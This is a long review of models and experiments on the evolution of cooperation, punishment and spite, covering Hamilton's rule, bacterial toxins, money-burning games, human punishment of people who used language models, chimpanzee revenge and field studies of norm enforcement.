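High returns favour cooperation in both Salahshour's model and Rand and Nowak's, but the models differ on strong punishment. In Salahshour's, more powerful punishment pools lower the return that cooperation needs, whereas in Rand and Nowak's, high cooperation requires very weak fines. One possible reason is that Salahshour's pools also punish non-payers on their own side, which stops people who do not punish from gradually replacing punishers. Salahshour's simulations also start with all the strategies present in similar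 numbers, so they are better evidence of which kind of punishment wins under those conditions than of how punishers could spread when they are rare.

Cooperation survives only in the models where cooperators have some advantage that their rivals lack, and giving everyone the same power to punish does not create that advantage.

| Model | Main assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hauert and colleagues | Only cooperators punish, and everyone must play | Defectors take over |
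| Hauert and colleagues | Only cooperators punish, and people can stay out | 86% contribute, most of them punishers |
| Rand and Nowak | Anyone can punish anyone, and people can stay out | 34% cooperate and 40% punish cooperators |
| Rand and Nowak | Anyone can punish anyone, and everyone must play | Almost nobody cooperates, and half the defectors punish cooperators |
| Hauser and colleagues | Anyone can punish anyone, and mutation is frequent | Selection does not favour cooperation |
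| García and Traulsen (2012) | Nonparticipants neither punish nor receive punishment | Cooperation recovers if mutation is rare |
| Hilbe and Traulsen (2012) | People know how their partners have punished | Cooperation evolves, with punishment only of those who fail to cooperate |
| García and Traulsen (2019) | People cannot see the punishment pools | Pools against cooperators reduce cooperation |
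| García and Traulsen (2019) | People can see the pools before they decide | A minority of supporters sustains cooperation |
| Szolnoki and Perc | Players copy neighbours, and some defectors do not punish | Cooperation can win if punishment is fairly expensive |
| Salahshour | Rival pools also punish non-payers on their own side | Punishing cooperators win if returns are high, antisocial punishers if they are low |
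| Sasaki and Uchida | Everyone agrees on reputations, and nobody makes mistakes | Reciprocators and defectors coexist, if reciprocators start above a minimum share |

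## When does selection favour spite, and how much spite do people show?

In Rand and Nowak's model, agents that punish cooperators spread because they keep a rival strategy out. Spite is harder to explain, because the actor takes a loss to harm someone and gets nothing back. In 1970, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection could favour it.

### Less related than average

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours a trait if

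RB > C

where C is what the trait costs the actor in offspring, B is what the recipient gains, and R is how closely the two are related. An altruist helps the recipient, so B is positive and R must be positive too. A spiteful individual harms the recipient, so B is negative, and RB can exceed the cost only if R is also negative.

Negative relatedness sounds impossible if relatedness means the share of genes that two individuals inherited from a common ancestor, because a share cannot fall below zero. But the R in Hamilton's rule compares the recipient with everyone else. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, write it as

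R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄)

Here Q is the probability that the actor and the recipient carry the same version of a gene, and Q̄ is its average over the whole population. Suppose Q̄ is 40 percent, but the actor picks a victim for whom Q is only 10 percent. R is then −0.3/0.6, or −0.5. If the actor loses one offspring and the victim loses three, RB is 1.5, which exceeds the actor's loss of one, so the tendency to harm spreads. The victim must be less likely than average to carry the actor's version of the gene. If a stranger is as likely as anyone else to carry it, R is zero, and harming the stranger brings no genetic benefit to offset the actor's lost offspring.

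In a small population, the actor is a noticeable part of the population average. Its relatedness to the population as a whole must be zero, and its relatedness to itself is 1, so its relatedness to the other N − 1 members must average −1/(N − 1). That is −1/3 in a population of four, but only about −0.001 in a population of 1,000. Hamilton concluded that spite was a curiosity of dying populations, "the final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree" (quoted in Gardner, 2004, *Developments in the theory of social evolution*).

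The biologist Edward O. Wilson proposed another route in 1975. An individual might harm someone to whom it is not negatively related at all, if a close relative directly benefits. With this third party, the rule becomes

R₁B + R₂D > C

where R₁ is the relatedness to the victim, R₂ the relatedness to the third party and D the third party's gain. Suppose a bird gives up one offspring to drive an unrelated neighbour from its nest, and the bird's sister moves in. If the neighbour loses three offspring and the sister gains three, the left side is 0 × (−3) + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, again more than the cost. Hamilton's kind of spite pays because the victim is less related than average, and Wilson's because a relative gains directly. A single act can do both.

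### Local competition

Hamilton's conclusion that spite needs a tiny population is less restrictive than it seems. In *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), Andy Gardner and Stuart West argue that the relevant population is the individuals who compete with one another for food, mates or places in the next generation. This group can be very small even in an abundant species.

Bacteria are the clearest example. Many make toxins called bacteriocins, which kill other bacteria of the same species but not the producer's own clones, because the clones are immune. Making the toxin is costly, and in some species releasing it kills the cell. If clones of the producer make up a share k of the local bacteria, and a share a of all competition is local, Gardner gives the producer's relatedness to its victims as

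R = −ak/(1 − ak)

When half of the local bacteria are clones and all competition is local, R is −1, and selection favours the toxin if it harms the victims more than it harms the producer. When only half of the competition is local, R is −1/3. When none is local, R is zero, because killing a neighbour makes no more room for the producer's clones than for other bacteria.

Fig wasps may be another case. In some species, wingless males hatch, mate and die inside a single fig, so they compete only with the other males there. Some have jaws that can cut a rival in two. Klaus Reinhold's 2003 model predicted that males able to recognise their brothers would attack only unrelated males. Gardner classes this as spite, because fighting usually harms the attacker more than it directly benefits him. But nobody had tested whether the wasps can recognise their brothers.

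The more local the competition, the more selection favours spite and the less it favours altruism. Altruists do worse than the selfish members of their own group, so they can spread only if their group outdoes other groups. Spiteful individuals lower their group's output and can spread only when success depends on doing better than others in the group. This is evidence against one form of coselection, in which the same environment favours both traits.

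Cooperation and spite can still reinforce each other when a single lineage has both. In the model in *Spite versus cheats*, selection for making toxins is stronger wherever conditions would also favour cooperation, which here means releasing a molecule that gathers iron for every bacterium nearby. A cooperative strain that is common locally grows fast, so putting a fixed amount of resources into toxins reduces its growth by a smaller proportion. The laboratory results fit the model, with toxin producers doing best at intermediate starting frequencies when their victims also released the molecule, and at higher frequencies when the victims were cheats.

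### Harming a rival in a small group

The effect of local competition is easiest to see with payoffs instead of genes. Suppose N individuals have equal payoffs, and one of them pays c to make one rival lose h. The attacker's payoff falls by c. The average payoff of the N − 1 rivals falls by h/(N − 1), because one of them bears the whole loss. Compared with the rivals' average, the attacker's position therefore changes by

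h/(N − 1) − c

so the attack pays if h/(N − 1) is greater than c. When one unit removes three, as in most punishment experiments, the results are:

| Group size | Fall in the rivals' average | Attacker's gain relative to that average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | +2.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| 100 | 0.03 | −0.97 |

In a group of four, the size used in the 16 cities, harming another player does not change one's payoff relative to the average of the others. A student there who punished another player at random lost as much as the other three lost on average.

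If only a fraction a of the attacker's competitors are in the group, the condition becomes ah/(N − 1) > c. When half of the competitors are outside the group, selection still favours attacking in a pair (1.5 > 1) but no longer does in a group of three (0.75 < 1).

It also matters whether selection compares payoffs with an average or ranks them. Suppose three players each hold 24 tokens. After one attack, the attacker has 23, the victim 21 and the bystander 24. The attacker is above the rivals' average of 22.5 but only in second place, so it is eliminated if only the top scorer survives. If selection removes only the lowest scorer, the attack protects the attacker in a group of any size. The same would be true if a developer were deciding which AI agents to keep.

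### Is this really spite?

Hamilton's rule gives the condition h/(N − 1) > c when R is −1/(N − 1), so several theorists have described indiscriminate harm in small populations as spite. Patel and colleagues argue that such harm is selfish. They count the offspring that survive to adulthood in a population with a fixed number of places, not just the offspring an individual produces.

Suppose the attacker gives up one offspring and the victim loses three. This frees four places, which everyone's offspring, including the attacker's, have an equal chance of filling. In a group of three, the attacker gets back 4/3 of a place on average, more than the one it gave up. In a group of four it gets back exactly one, and in a larger group less than one. Harming at random therefore spreads only when it leaves the attacker with more surviving offspring, which makes it selfish.

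Patel and colleagues apply this to "super-territories". Some biologists had suggested that animals hold more land than they need to keep others from breeding. In their reanalysis, selection favours the same territory size as in the original model, and that size shrinks in proportion as the population grows. But the owner benefits, because its offspring face less competition for space.

Neither way of counting changes which individuals spread, but they differ in what else has to be true. If Patel and colleagues are right, real spite needs victims who are less related to the actor than those who gain from their loss are. They conclude that the actor must be able to tell the two groups apart.

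Spite can evolve without actors recognising their victims. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, modelled individuals who lower their own fitness by releasing a lasting pollutant that harms only later generations. When the pollutant drifted much farther than the polluters' offspring, it landed mostly on other families' descendants, and polluting evolved even in local populations of 50. The polluters died before the harm began, so they could not have benefited from it. The victims still have to be less related to the polluter than average, but geography can ensure this.

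### Spite as a commitment

Economists have a separate explanation of spite that does not involve relatives. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes simple models in which preferences spread according to the payoffs they bring. In these models, selection favours altruism when one person's efforts benefit the other, and can favour spite when each person's efforts harm the other.

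Suppose two fishers sell at the same market, where the price of a fish is 12 minus the total number they bring. If both care only about their own income, each brings four fish, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Now suppose one of them cares only about out-earning the other. This fisher will bring six fish whatever the other does, because the extra fish also lower the price the other gets. If the other fisher knows this, the best response is to bring only three. The price is then 3, and the spiteful fisher earns 18 while the other earns 9. The spiteful fisher earns more than the 16 a self-interested one would, because the other brings fewer fish when facing someone who is plainly willing to lose money to hurt them.

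But spite this strong cannot take over, because two such fishers would bring 12 fish between them and earn nothing. In this example, the stable preference is to value each unit the other fisher loses at a third of a unit of one's own income. Both fishers then bring 4.5 fish on average and earn 13.5, less than the 16 that two self-interested fishers would earn. Yet a self-interested newcomer would earn only about 13, because the others would know that the newcomer would bring fewer fish if they brought more.

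The payoffs in this example are quadratic. Possajennikov found in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* that spiteful preferences are stable for a wide range of values with payoffs of this type. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed in 2007 that the commitment effect leads selection to move a population away from pure self-interest in almost every game where people can see one another's preferences, though not always towards spite.

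The effect disappears when preferences are hidden. The other fisher then brings four fish, as they would against an ordinary competitor. The spiteful fisher still brings six, but because the other fisher doesn't give way, the price drops to 2 and the spiteful fisher earns 12 instead of 16. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved more generally that if preferences are private and people meet at random in a large population, selection leads back to self-interest. Possajennikov likewise found that only selfish preferences are stable when people cannot observe each other's preferences.

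People can partly infer each other's preferences from temper, reputation and past behaviour, so the theory does not rule out that spite works as a commitment in people. But it implies that spite brings no advantage as a commitment in an anonymous experiment.

### Spite, fairness and networks

In some models of the ultimatum game, spite makes other people behave fairly. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

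Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, use a simple version of the ultimatum game in which everyone acts as both proposer and responder, and an offer is either 50 or 10 percent of the sum. They define a spiteful player as one who offers 10 percent but rejects 10 percent from others. By rejecting a low offer, this player loses 10 percent of the sum and the proposer loses 90 percent. Someone who expects to meet spiteful players therefore does better to offer half, which they accept, than to offer 10 percent and get nothing.

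Forber and Smead showed in 2014 that fairness can evolve through spite in this way if players meet others with a different strategy more often than they would by chance. This condition matters because two spiteful players never reach a deal, whichever of them proposes, so spite does best when they seldom meet.

Patra and colleagues replaced this condition with prejudice. Prejudiced players in their model offer more to other prejudiced players and accept less from them, and treat everyone else worse. When the prejudice was strong enough that these adjustments reached half the difference between the high and low offers, the share of players with a spiteful strategy jumped from a low level to about half the population. Hostility to outsiders did not cause the jump without favouritism towards insiders.

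Above the threshold, two prejudiced players always reach a deal, even if both have a spiteful strategy, because one raises the low offer by enough to meet the other's reduced demand. Since nearly everybody in the larger simulated populations was prejudiced, most encounters destroyed nothing. The model explains how a readiness to harm outsiders could become common, but its figure of one half doesn't measure how often people commit harmful acts.

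*Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026) models two players who bargain repeatedly over a resource that can run down, such as a fishery. One player owns it and the other has the skill to harvest it. Each deal uses up some of the resource, and each failure to agree lets it recover. If it regrows quickly, the players mostly divide it fairly and show little spite. If it regrows slowly, a cycle can develop. While the resource is depleted, the owner offers little, the harvester demands half, and both get nothing. The resource then recovers, the players share it fairly, and it runs down again.

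The researchers call the refusals spiteful because both players give up income. But a refusal also lets the resource recover, which raises what both players can earn later, even though neither seems to intend this. The refusals are therefore not spite in the strict sense.

Spite can also spread through a social network and leave everyone worse off. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) models this with agents who meet in pairs. Two "social" agents earn 1 each. A spiteful agent gives up c to reduce its partner's earnings by b, where b + c = 1, so two spiteful agents earn nothing. If b is 0.75 and c is 0.25, a spiteful agent that meets a social one earns 0.75 and leaves its partner with 0.25.

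If agents met at random, spite would die out. In the standard theory, it spreads only if r is greater than c/b, where r is the probability that an agent is matched with the opposite type instead of at random. With these values, r would have to exceed one third. In Fulker and colleagues' model, 50 agents instead learn from experience whom to visit, and they sometimes copy agents with a higher average payoff per meeting.

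All the agents learned to visit social agents, so spiteful agents met mostly social partners and received few visits themselves. Social agents received visits from both types, and the spiteful visitors lowered their average payoff. Once spiteful agents had the higher average payoff, others began to copy them. In a simplified version of the model, a single spiteful agent can convert the whole population if b is more than three times c. When no social agents are left, everybody earns nothing.

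The outcome depends partly on how the agents judge success. When they copied whoever had the highest total payoff, spite quickly died out, because the popular social agents had far more meetings. Spite also failed to take over when agents were very slow to forget past payoffs, since they kept visiting former partners who had turned spiteful. Real people who envy a popular neighbour's total wealth might copy the neighbour's social behaviour instead of becoming spiteful.

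### How often people pay to harm others

Experimenters study spite in people with money-burning games, in which a player can destroy part of another player's earnings. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) concluded that people would pay to do this. Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) also found that many people would destroy a stranger's money when random losses could hide what they had done. In a later experiment by Abbink and Herrmann, about 10 percent did so when nothing hid their choice.

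Scarcity may increase spite. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann reported in 2014 that people burned money more often where resources were scarce than where they were plentiful. Scarcity also tends to make people compete, so their effects are hard to separate. In a 2016 experiment, Barker and Barclay found that local competition makes people more willing to harm others, as Gardner and West's theory predicts.

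Watson and colleagues think the earlier experiments exaggerate how spiteful people are. In several of them, including Abbink and Sadrieh's, destroying money cost the player nothing, so the act was not spite by the usual definition. In most, players could only do harm or do nothing, so someone who was bored, or who would have preferred to give money away, had no other way to take part. Journals are also less likely to publish experiments that find no spite.

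They therefore gave 346 people recruited online a choice between helping and harming. Participants first earned points in a short game. Each could then spend up to ten of those points, and every point spent either added three to an anonymous partner's score or removed three. The partner was in fact a computer program, but the participants did not know that. Based on earlier results, the researchers expected between 10 and 40 percent to be spiteful. The results were:

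| Choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Raised the partner's score | 66% |
| Left it unchanged | 25% |
| Lowered it | 8% |

Even 8 percent may be too high. Of the 29 people who lowered the score, only 16 later answered a question about what they had done, and seven of those answered incorrectly, perhaps because they had misunderstood the choice or were embarrassed by it. On the other hand, the instructions called the other person a "partner", and the first game resembled an exercise in trust, which may have made people kinder than usual.

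Watson and colleagues also tested whether spite is contagious. They told most participants, falsely, that the majority of earlier players or the highest earner had helped, harmed or ignored their partners. On a scale from −10 to 10, people who heard about harm gave about 1.25 points less than people who heard about help, but on average they still helped. It made no difference whether the example came from the majority or from the highest earner. Hearing about harm seems to have made people less generous without making many of them spiteful, so the experiment offers little support for the kind of contagion in Fulker and colleagues' model.

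People are much more willing to destroy earnings they consider undeserved. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) asked 491 people in Britain to judge workers who had counted small pictures in a grid for a bonus of £1. Some of the workers could press a button to see the correct answer from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each judge had 40 pence, and each penny spent destroyed five pence of a worker's bonus. Judges kept any money they did not spend and gained nothing from the destruction.

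When a worker had had no access to the model, judges destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus on average. The amount rose with each task on which the worker had used it:

| Tasks done with the model, out of five | Bonus destroyed when judges knew the actual use | Bonus destroyed when judges saw only the worker's own report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
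| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

These are shares of money, so they aren't directly comparable with the 8 percent of people who were spiteful in Watson and colleagues' experiment. At least half of the judges destroyed nothing when the worker had no access to the model, and at least half destroyed 20 percent or more of the bonus when the worker had used it for all five tasks.

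Judges who thought a worker lazy tended to destroy more, and judges who often used language models themselves increased the penalty less as use rose. Both findings suggest that the judges were reacting to a shortcut rather than being hostile to everyone. But the workers had broken no rule, since the experimenters had provided the button, and the judges could not benefit later from the fines because they had no prospect of meeting the workers again. Their behaviour was spiteful in its effects, even if most of them would probably have called it fairness. The 10 percent they took from workers who had no access to the model is harder to explain as fairness, although the judges, like players in most earlier experiments, could not give money instead.

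## Do cooperation, punishment and spite come as a package in humans?

Competition with close neighbours favours spite and works against altruism, yet people help strangers, pay to punish cheats and sometimes harm people who have done nothing wrong. In *Punishment and spite, the dark side of cooperation* (2010), the psychologist Keith Jensen argued that punishment may be essential to cooperation among unrelated people on the scale seen in humans, and that spite may motivate some of it. Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* quotes him as saying that spite reflects "how much you care what actually happens to the other guy". Helping and spite may therefore share a root, since someone wholly indifferent to other people's welfare would have no reason to help or hurt them.

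If cooperation, punishment and spite do come from one disposition, they should tend to occur in the same people.

### Do the people who cooperate also punish?

Cooperation, punishment and spite appear to be linked in many public goods experiments. In *The cost of noise*, for instance, players who contributed more also spent more on prosocial punishment and less on antisocial punishment. But contributions are a poor measure of willingness to cooperate. A player may contribute only because they fear a fine, or contribute nothing because they expect the others to do the same.

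In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) first measured willingness to cooperate by finding out how much each participant would contribute at different levels of contribution by the rest of the group. About 49 percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 27 percent were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. The researchers left out the rest, who fitted neither description. Participants then played a single round of the public goods game, some with punishment and some without. Each unit spent on punishment removed two from the target.

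| | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution without punishment | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Average spending on punishing lower contributors | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| Share who punished when they met a lower contributor | 44% | 57% |

When punishment was possible, the free riders raised their contributions almost to the cooperators' level, and then punished people who had given less than they had. Only 46 people in the two groups met a lower contributor, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in how the groups punished. But the small difference observed was the opposite of what we would expect if a common disposition led people to both cooperate and punish. A second study, with 272 people, varied the price of punishment to separate the possible motives, and found that these were also similar for free riders and cooperators.

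The two types did differ in some ways. Conditional cooperators were more likely to punish a low contributor when the rest of the group had given a lot, as if defending a standard, while free riders were less likely to. Free riders were also angrier at people who had contributed more than they had.

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), whom Raihani and Bshary cite, looked for stable dispositions in more than 1,400 people. Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and again about four months later, but their cooperation did not predict whether they would punish people who broke a norm. Cooperativeness therefore seems to be a lasting trait that does not include a willingness to punish.

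Punishing may also be partly heritable. In a 2007 study of Swedish twins, Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues attributed more than 40 percent of the variation in rejecting ultimatum offers to genetic differences. But two heritable traits can have separate genetic causes, so this doesn't show that cooperation and punishment come as a package. To show a shared genetic cause, researchers would have to find that one twin's cooperation predicts the other's punishment better in identical twins than in fraternal ones.

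Such a genetic link is at least possible in bacteria. *Spite versus cheats* describes how *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* takes up its iron-gathering molecule through a receptor that also lets in one of the species' toxins. A cheat that evolves to use another strain's molecule may therefore become vulnerable to that strain's toxin.

The link between generosity and punishment may depend on where people live. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports that people who gave more to others also paid more to punish in one lowland community, but not in the other communities studied. If all humans shared a disposition to do both, the result should have been more consistent.

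### Fair and unfair punishers

Another way to test for a package is to ask whether the same people use prosocial and antisocial punishment. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) compared people's behavior in the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Among people who rejected low ultimatum offers, some divided the money fairly as dictators and others kept nearly everything. According to *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, a rejection alone cannot show whether someone wants to enforce fairness or to avoid ending up with less than the other player.

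*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (2017) used another game to separate the two groups. People who rejected unfair offers and also punished unfairness to third parties behaved generously in other games. People who rejected unfair offers but did not punish unfairness to others behaved selfishly. Two brain areas involved in reward were larger in the second group. The researchers infer that only spiteful punishers look forward to the target's suffering, but the size of a brain area is weak evidence for that.

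This seems to contradict a 2014 paper by Eriksson and colleagues, *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same*. They found that people who punished where punishment usually helps the group were also more likely to punish where it usually doesn't, and that punishing was unrelated to contributing. In the 16 cities, too, most students who punished someone who had contributed at least as much as they had also punished people who had contributed less.

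The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. If generosity and punishment are unrelated, any sample of punishers will include both generous and selfish people. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, for example, 75 of the 88 people who punished as third parties had been fair as dictators, and 13 had not. These figures show a link between fairness and punishment only if fairness was less common among those who did not punish.

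Personality studies suggest that hostile people punish more widely, including when the other person doesn't deserve it. In *How Narcissism Shapes Responses to Antisocial and Prosocial Behavior*, people could stick pins into a doll that represented another participant. Among people low in narcissism, the odds of doing so were about six times higher if the other person had behaved antisocially, while those high in narcissism made no such distinction. However, people gave up nothing to use the pins, and the pins hurt nobody.

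The personality evidence also conflicts with the brain study. The spiteful people in Martínez and Maner's studies punished selfishness towards third parties, apparently out of a desire for retribution, whereas those classed as spiteful in the brain study did not. This may be because Martínez and Maner used a personality measure, while the brain study defined spiteful people partly as those who did not punish on behalf of others.

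Overall, the evidence suggests that cooperation and punishment do not come from a single disposition. There is better evidence for a general readiness to punish, which some people direct at cheats and others at almost anyone.

### Punishment as competition

Raihani and Bshary offer a reason why cooperation and punishment don't always occur in the same people. If punishment spread because it let people catch up with or overtake their rivals, punishers need not be cooperative, and their targets need not have done anything wrong. Any improvement in the target's behaviour would be a by-product.

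In an experiment by Raihani and McAuliffe, one player could steal from another. The victim always lost the same amount, but the thief could end up poorer than the victim, equally well off or richer. Victims punished mainly when the thief ended up richer, and the loss alone did not prompt them to punish. In a later experiment by Bone and Raihani, people preferred a fine that left both players with the same amount. When no available fine would do that, many chose the harshest one, which left them much richer than the other player.

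The competitive account also explains why several experiments found the most punishment in the last round, when it can no longer deter anyone in the group. But anger would explain this equally well, since people who had held back for fear of retaliation could finally act on their anger.

Competition is a less convincing motive for cooperators. In Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's Swiss experiment, they kept punishing even when a fine could not narrow the gap in earnings. People can therefore impose the same fine for different reasons, some out of rivalry and others to hit back. Raihani and Bshary accept that some people punish to change others' behaviour, but argue that researchers have paid too little attention to competition.

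### What chimpanzees do

Comparing species can show whether revenge depends on human-like cooperation. Jensen and colleagues gave chimpanzees a rope they could pull to collapse a table and send the food on it out of everyone's reach. Kenneally reports in *Simian crime and punishment* that the chimpanzees did this about 30 percent of the time when they could see food but not reach it, whether or not another chimpanzee was eating it. The figure rose to about half when the other chimpanzee had taken the food from them, according to Live Science.

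Chimpanzees seem to take little interest in what others get. In an earlier test described in the Max Planck Society's *In spite of ourselves* (2006), a chimpanzee could pull food towards another chimpanzee or an empty room, and got none itself either way. The animals showed neither altruism nor spite. In *Chimpanzees are rational maximizers in an ultimatum game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello found no sign that chimpanzees would give up food to punish an unfair offer.

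Chimpanzees also do not readily act on behalf of others. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports that researchers could not get them to collapse the table on a thief that had robbed someone else, although observers have seen chimpanzees break up fights between others. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* reports a similar limit on kindness. In the experiments it describes, chimpanzees returned a favour to a partner that had apparently taken a risk for them, but did not reward chimpanzees they had seen helping others.

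Revenge can therefore exist without large-scale cooperation or punishment on behalf of others. The pattern also fits Jensen's idea that human helpfulness and spite both grew out of a concern with what others get, since chimpanzees in these tests largely lacked that concern as well as helpfulness and spite. But humans are a single species and differ from chimpanzees in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that one trait led to the other. Capuchin monkeys further complicate the comparison, because they removed food from better-off partners even though they cooperate on a much smaller scale than humans. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* also cites experiments in which chimpanzees refused to take part when a partner received more, which suggests that they sometimes care about unequal outcomes.

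### Does cooperation outside the laboratory need punishment?

Cooperation might depend on punishment even if the people who cooperate are not the ones who punish. In the laboratory, contributions often collapse without the threat of a fine. Guala (2012), in *Reciprocity*, argues that researchers have drawn two conclusions from this. One is that people have punitive motives, which such experiments can measure. The other is that costly punishment sustains cooperation in ordinary life, for which Guala found almost no evidence.

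Anthropologists' accounts of small societies contain plenty of violence, but Guala attributes most of it to sexual jealousy and notes that revenge often splits groups. People usually have less risky ways of dealing with those who do not share or do their part. Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana. Only 8 percent had bad consequences for the punishers, even counting the loss of a relationship, and none of those episodes concerned sharing or free riding. Hadza foragers in Tanzania told another anthropologist that they move away from someone who is lazy or stingy.

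Guala also retells an incident among the Mbuti of central Africa. A hunter named Cephu secretly placed his net in front of the others' and caught the first animal. The others mocked him, suggested he could leave, and took all the meat from his hut. He lost a great deal, but no single punisher risked much, and the rest of the camp ate the meat. Later that evening someone brought him food.

In *Has punishment played a role in the evolution of cooperation?* (2010), Nicolas Baumard reviewed similar evidence and concluded that hunter-gatherers rarely punish cheats. They avoid cheats and find other partners, so the cheats lose the benefits of cooperation without anybody sacrificing anything to harm them.

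Withdrawing cooperation can be enough between two people who expect to meet again. Suppose each earns 2 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and someone who defects against a cooperator earns 3. If a single defection ends cooperation for good, and w is the chance of another round after each one, cooperating pays if

2/(1 − w) ≥ 3 + w/(1 − w)

which holds whenever w is at least one half. Guala accepts that this works poorly in large groups, where withdrawing cooperation also hurts the other cooperators, and where people often lack information about who cheated.

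In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could cooperate, defect or pay to punish. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings. The people who earned the most rarely punished and tended to answer defection with defection. This shows that people can do well without punishing, but it does not prove that punishing made people poorer, because those who happened to meet more defectors had more reason to punish and would have earned less anyway.

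Raihani and Bshary add that the laboratory evidence may exaggerate the effect of fines. A free rider who contributes more after a fine may be responding to the other players' higher contributions. In several two-player experiments, defectors did not become more cooperative after punishment once the researchers controlled for whether the partner had cooperated.

There are good replies to the sceptics. Punishment could be rare and still be necessary for cooperation, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. Some societies also punish free riders severely. Among the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, men beat members of their own age group who desert or show cowardice in raids. Raihani and Bshary respond that nobody has compared this with a case where punishment was impossible, and that men have other reasons to join a raid, such as captured livestock. The Turkana also reach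 a consensus before they punish, which makes retaliation less likely.

Field experiments show that some people do confront strangers. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) describes 404 trials in which an actor dropped litter beside a lone passenger at one of two railway stations in Cologne. In half of the trials, the actor also spilled some books a few seconds later, so the passenger could punish by not helping.

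| | Dropped a coffee cup | Dropped a large bag of rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| Confronted the actor, no books spilled | 19% | 21% |
| Confronted the actor, books spilled | 11% | 8% |
| Helped with the books | 13% | 12% |

In an earlier experiment at the same place, 43 percent helped an actor who had not littered. Refusing to help was therefore a more common punishment than speaking up, and it took no effort.

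In the laboratory, people spend at least twice as much on punishing large offences as small ones. The passengers did not punish the larger offence more, although other people surveyed at the stations thought it was worse. Among respondents who were bothered by the littering but would not have spoken up, 54 percent gave fear of retaliation as their reason when the litter was a cup, and 67 percent when it was a bag.

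Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, asked 257 Dutch adults to report offences over two weeks. Participants gossiped about the offender in 44 percent of cases, confronted them in 35 percent and avoided them in 35 percent, sometimes doing more than one. They confronted offenders less, and gossiped about and avoided them more, when they considered the offence worse. Because these are self-reports, participants may have presented themselves as bolder than they were.

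Confrontation is fairly common in everyday life, but it is mostly verbal, and people use it less in the situations where it matters most in models of costly punishment. The evidence suggests that cooperation depends on punishment only to a limited extent. Cooperation requires some way to make cheating unprofitable, and in anonymous laboratory groups a fine may be the only one available. Where people can leave, gossip, refuse help or choose other partners, they can sustain a good deal of cooperation without anyone wanting to harm the cheat.

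### Altruism and hostility to outsiders

A separate argument links cooperation within groups to hostility between them. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates people who inherit two traits independently, altruism and parochialism. Altruists help their group at a loss to themselves. Parochial people are hostile to other groups, so they miss the gains that tolerant people get from peaceful dealings with those groups. Only people who are both altruistic and parochial fight, because fighting is dangerous and the whole group shares the benefits of winning. When groups go to war, the side with more fighters is more likely to win, and its descendants replace some of the losers.

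Neither altruism nor parochialism could spread alone, because altruists did worse than the other members of their group and parochial people lost the benefits of trade. But groups of people with both traits won wars, and this could more than make up for both losses. The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states, a warlike one full of parochial altruists or a peaceful one full of tolerant non-altruists.

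This model is the clearest case of two traits that need each other, since a person can inherit either one without the other. But the result depends on war making altruism advantageous. Tolerant altruists in the model get few of the benefits of reciprocity, reputation or choosing good partners, any of which could support altruism in peacetime. The model also explains hostility to outsiders, which is different from punishing a generous member of one's own group. The Swiss army experiment suggests that even this hostility depends on whether the groups are competing.

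### Do the same conditions reward all three?

Cooperation and revenge could also spread together because both are advantageous when individuals deal repeatedly with the same partners. Chimpanzees, for example, return both favours and injuries. The Dutch reports fit this explanation, since people were more likely to confront offenders whose welfare they valued, and they will usually have to deal with those people again.

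In *The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation* (2011), Marlowe and colleagues compared societies of different sizes to test whether more generous societies are also more vengeful, as they should be if the same conditions always rewarded both. People in smaller societies gave away less money in the dictator game and punished less often on behalf of a third party, but they were just as ready to reject a low offer made to themselves. Marlowe and colleagues conclude that anger at one's own mistreatment is close to universal and could have supported the first human cooperation, while generosity to strangers and third-party punishment came with larger societies. They call the older form of punishment "spiteful" because people retaliate for themselves and not for the group, though by the usual definition it is closer to revenge.

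Comparisons between large and small societies suggest two separate pairings. Favours go with revenge among people who know each other, and generosity goes with third-party punishment among strangers. Other differences between the societies might explain these patterns.

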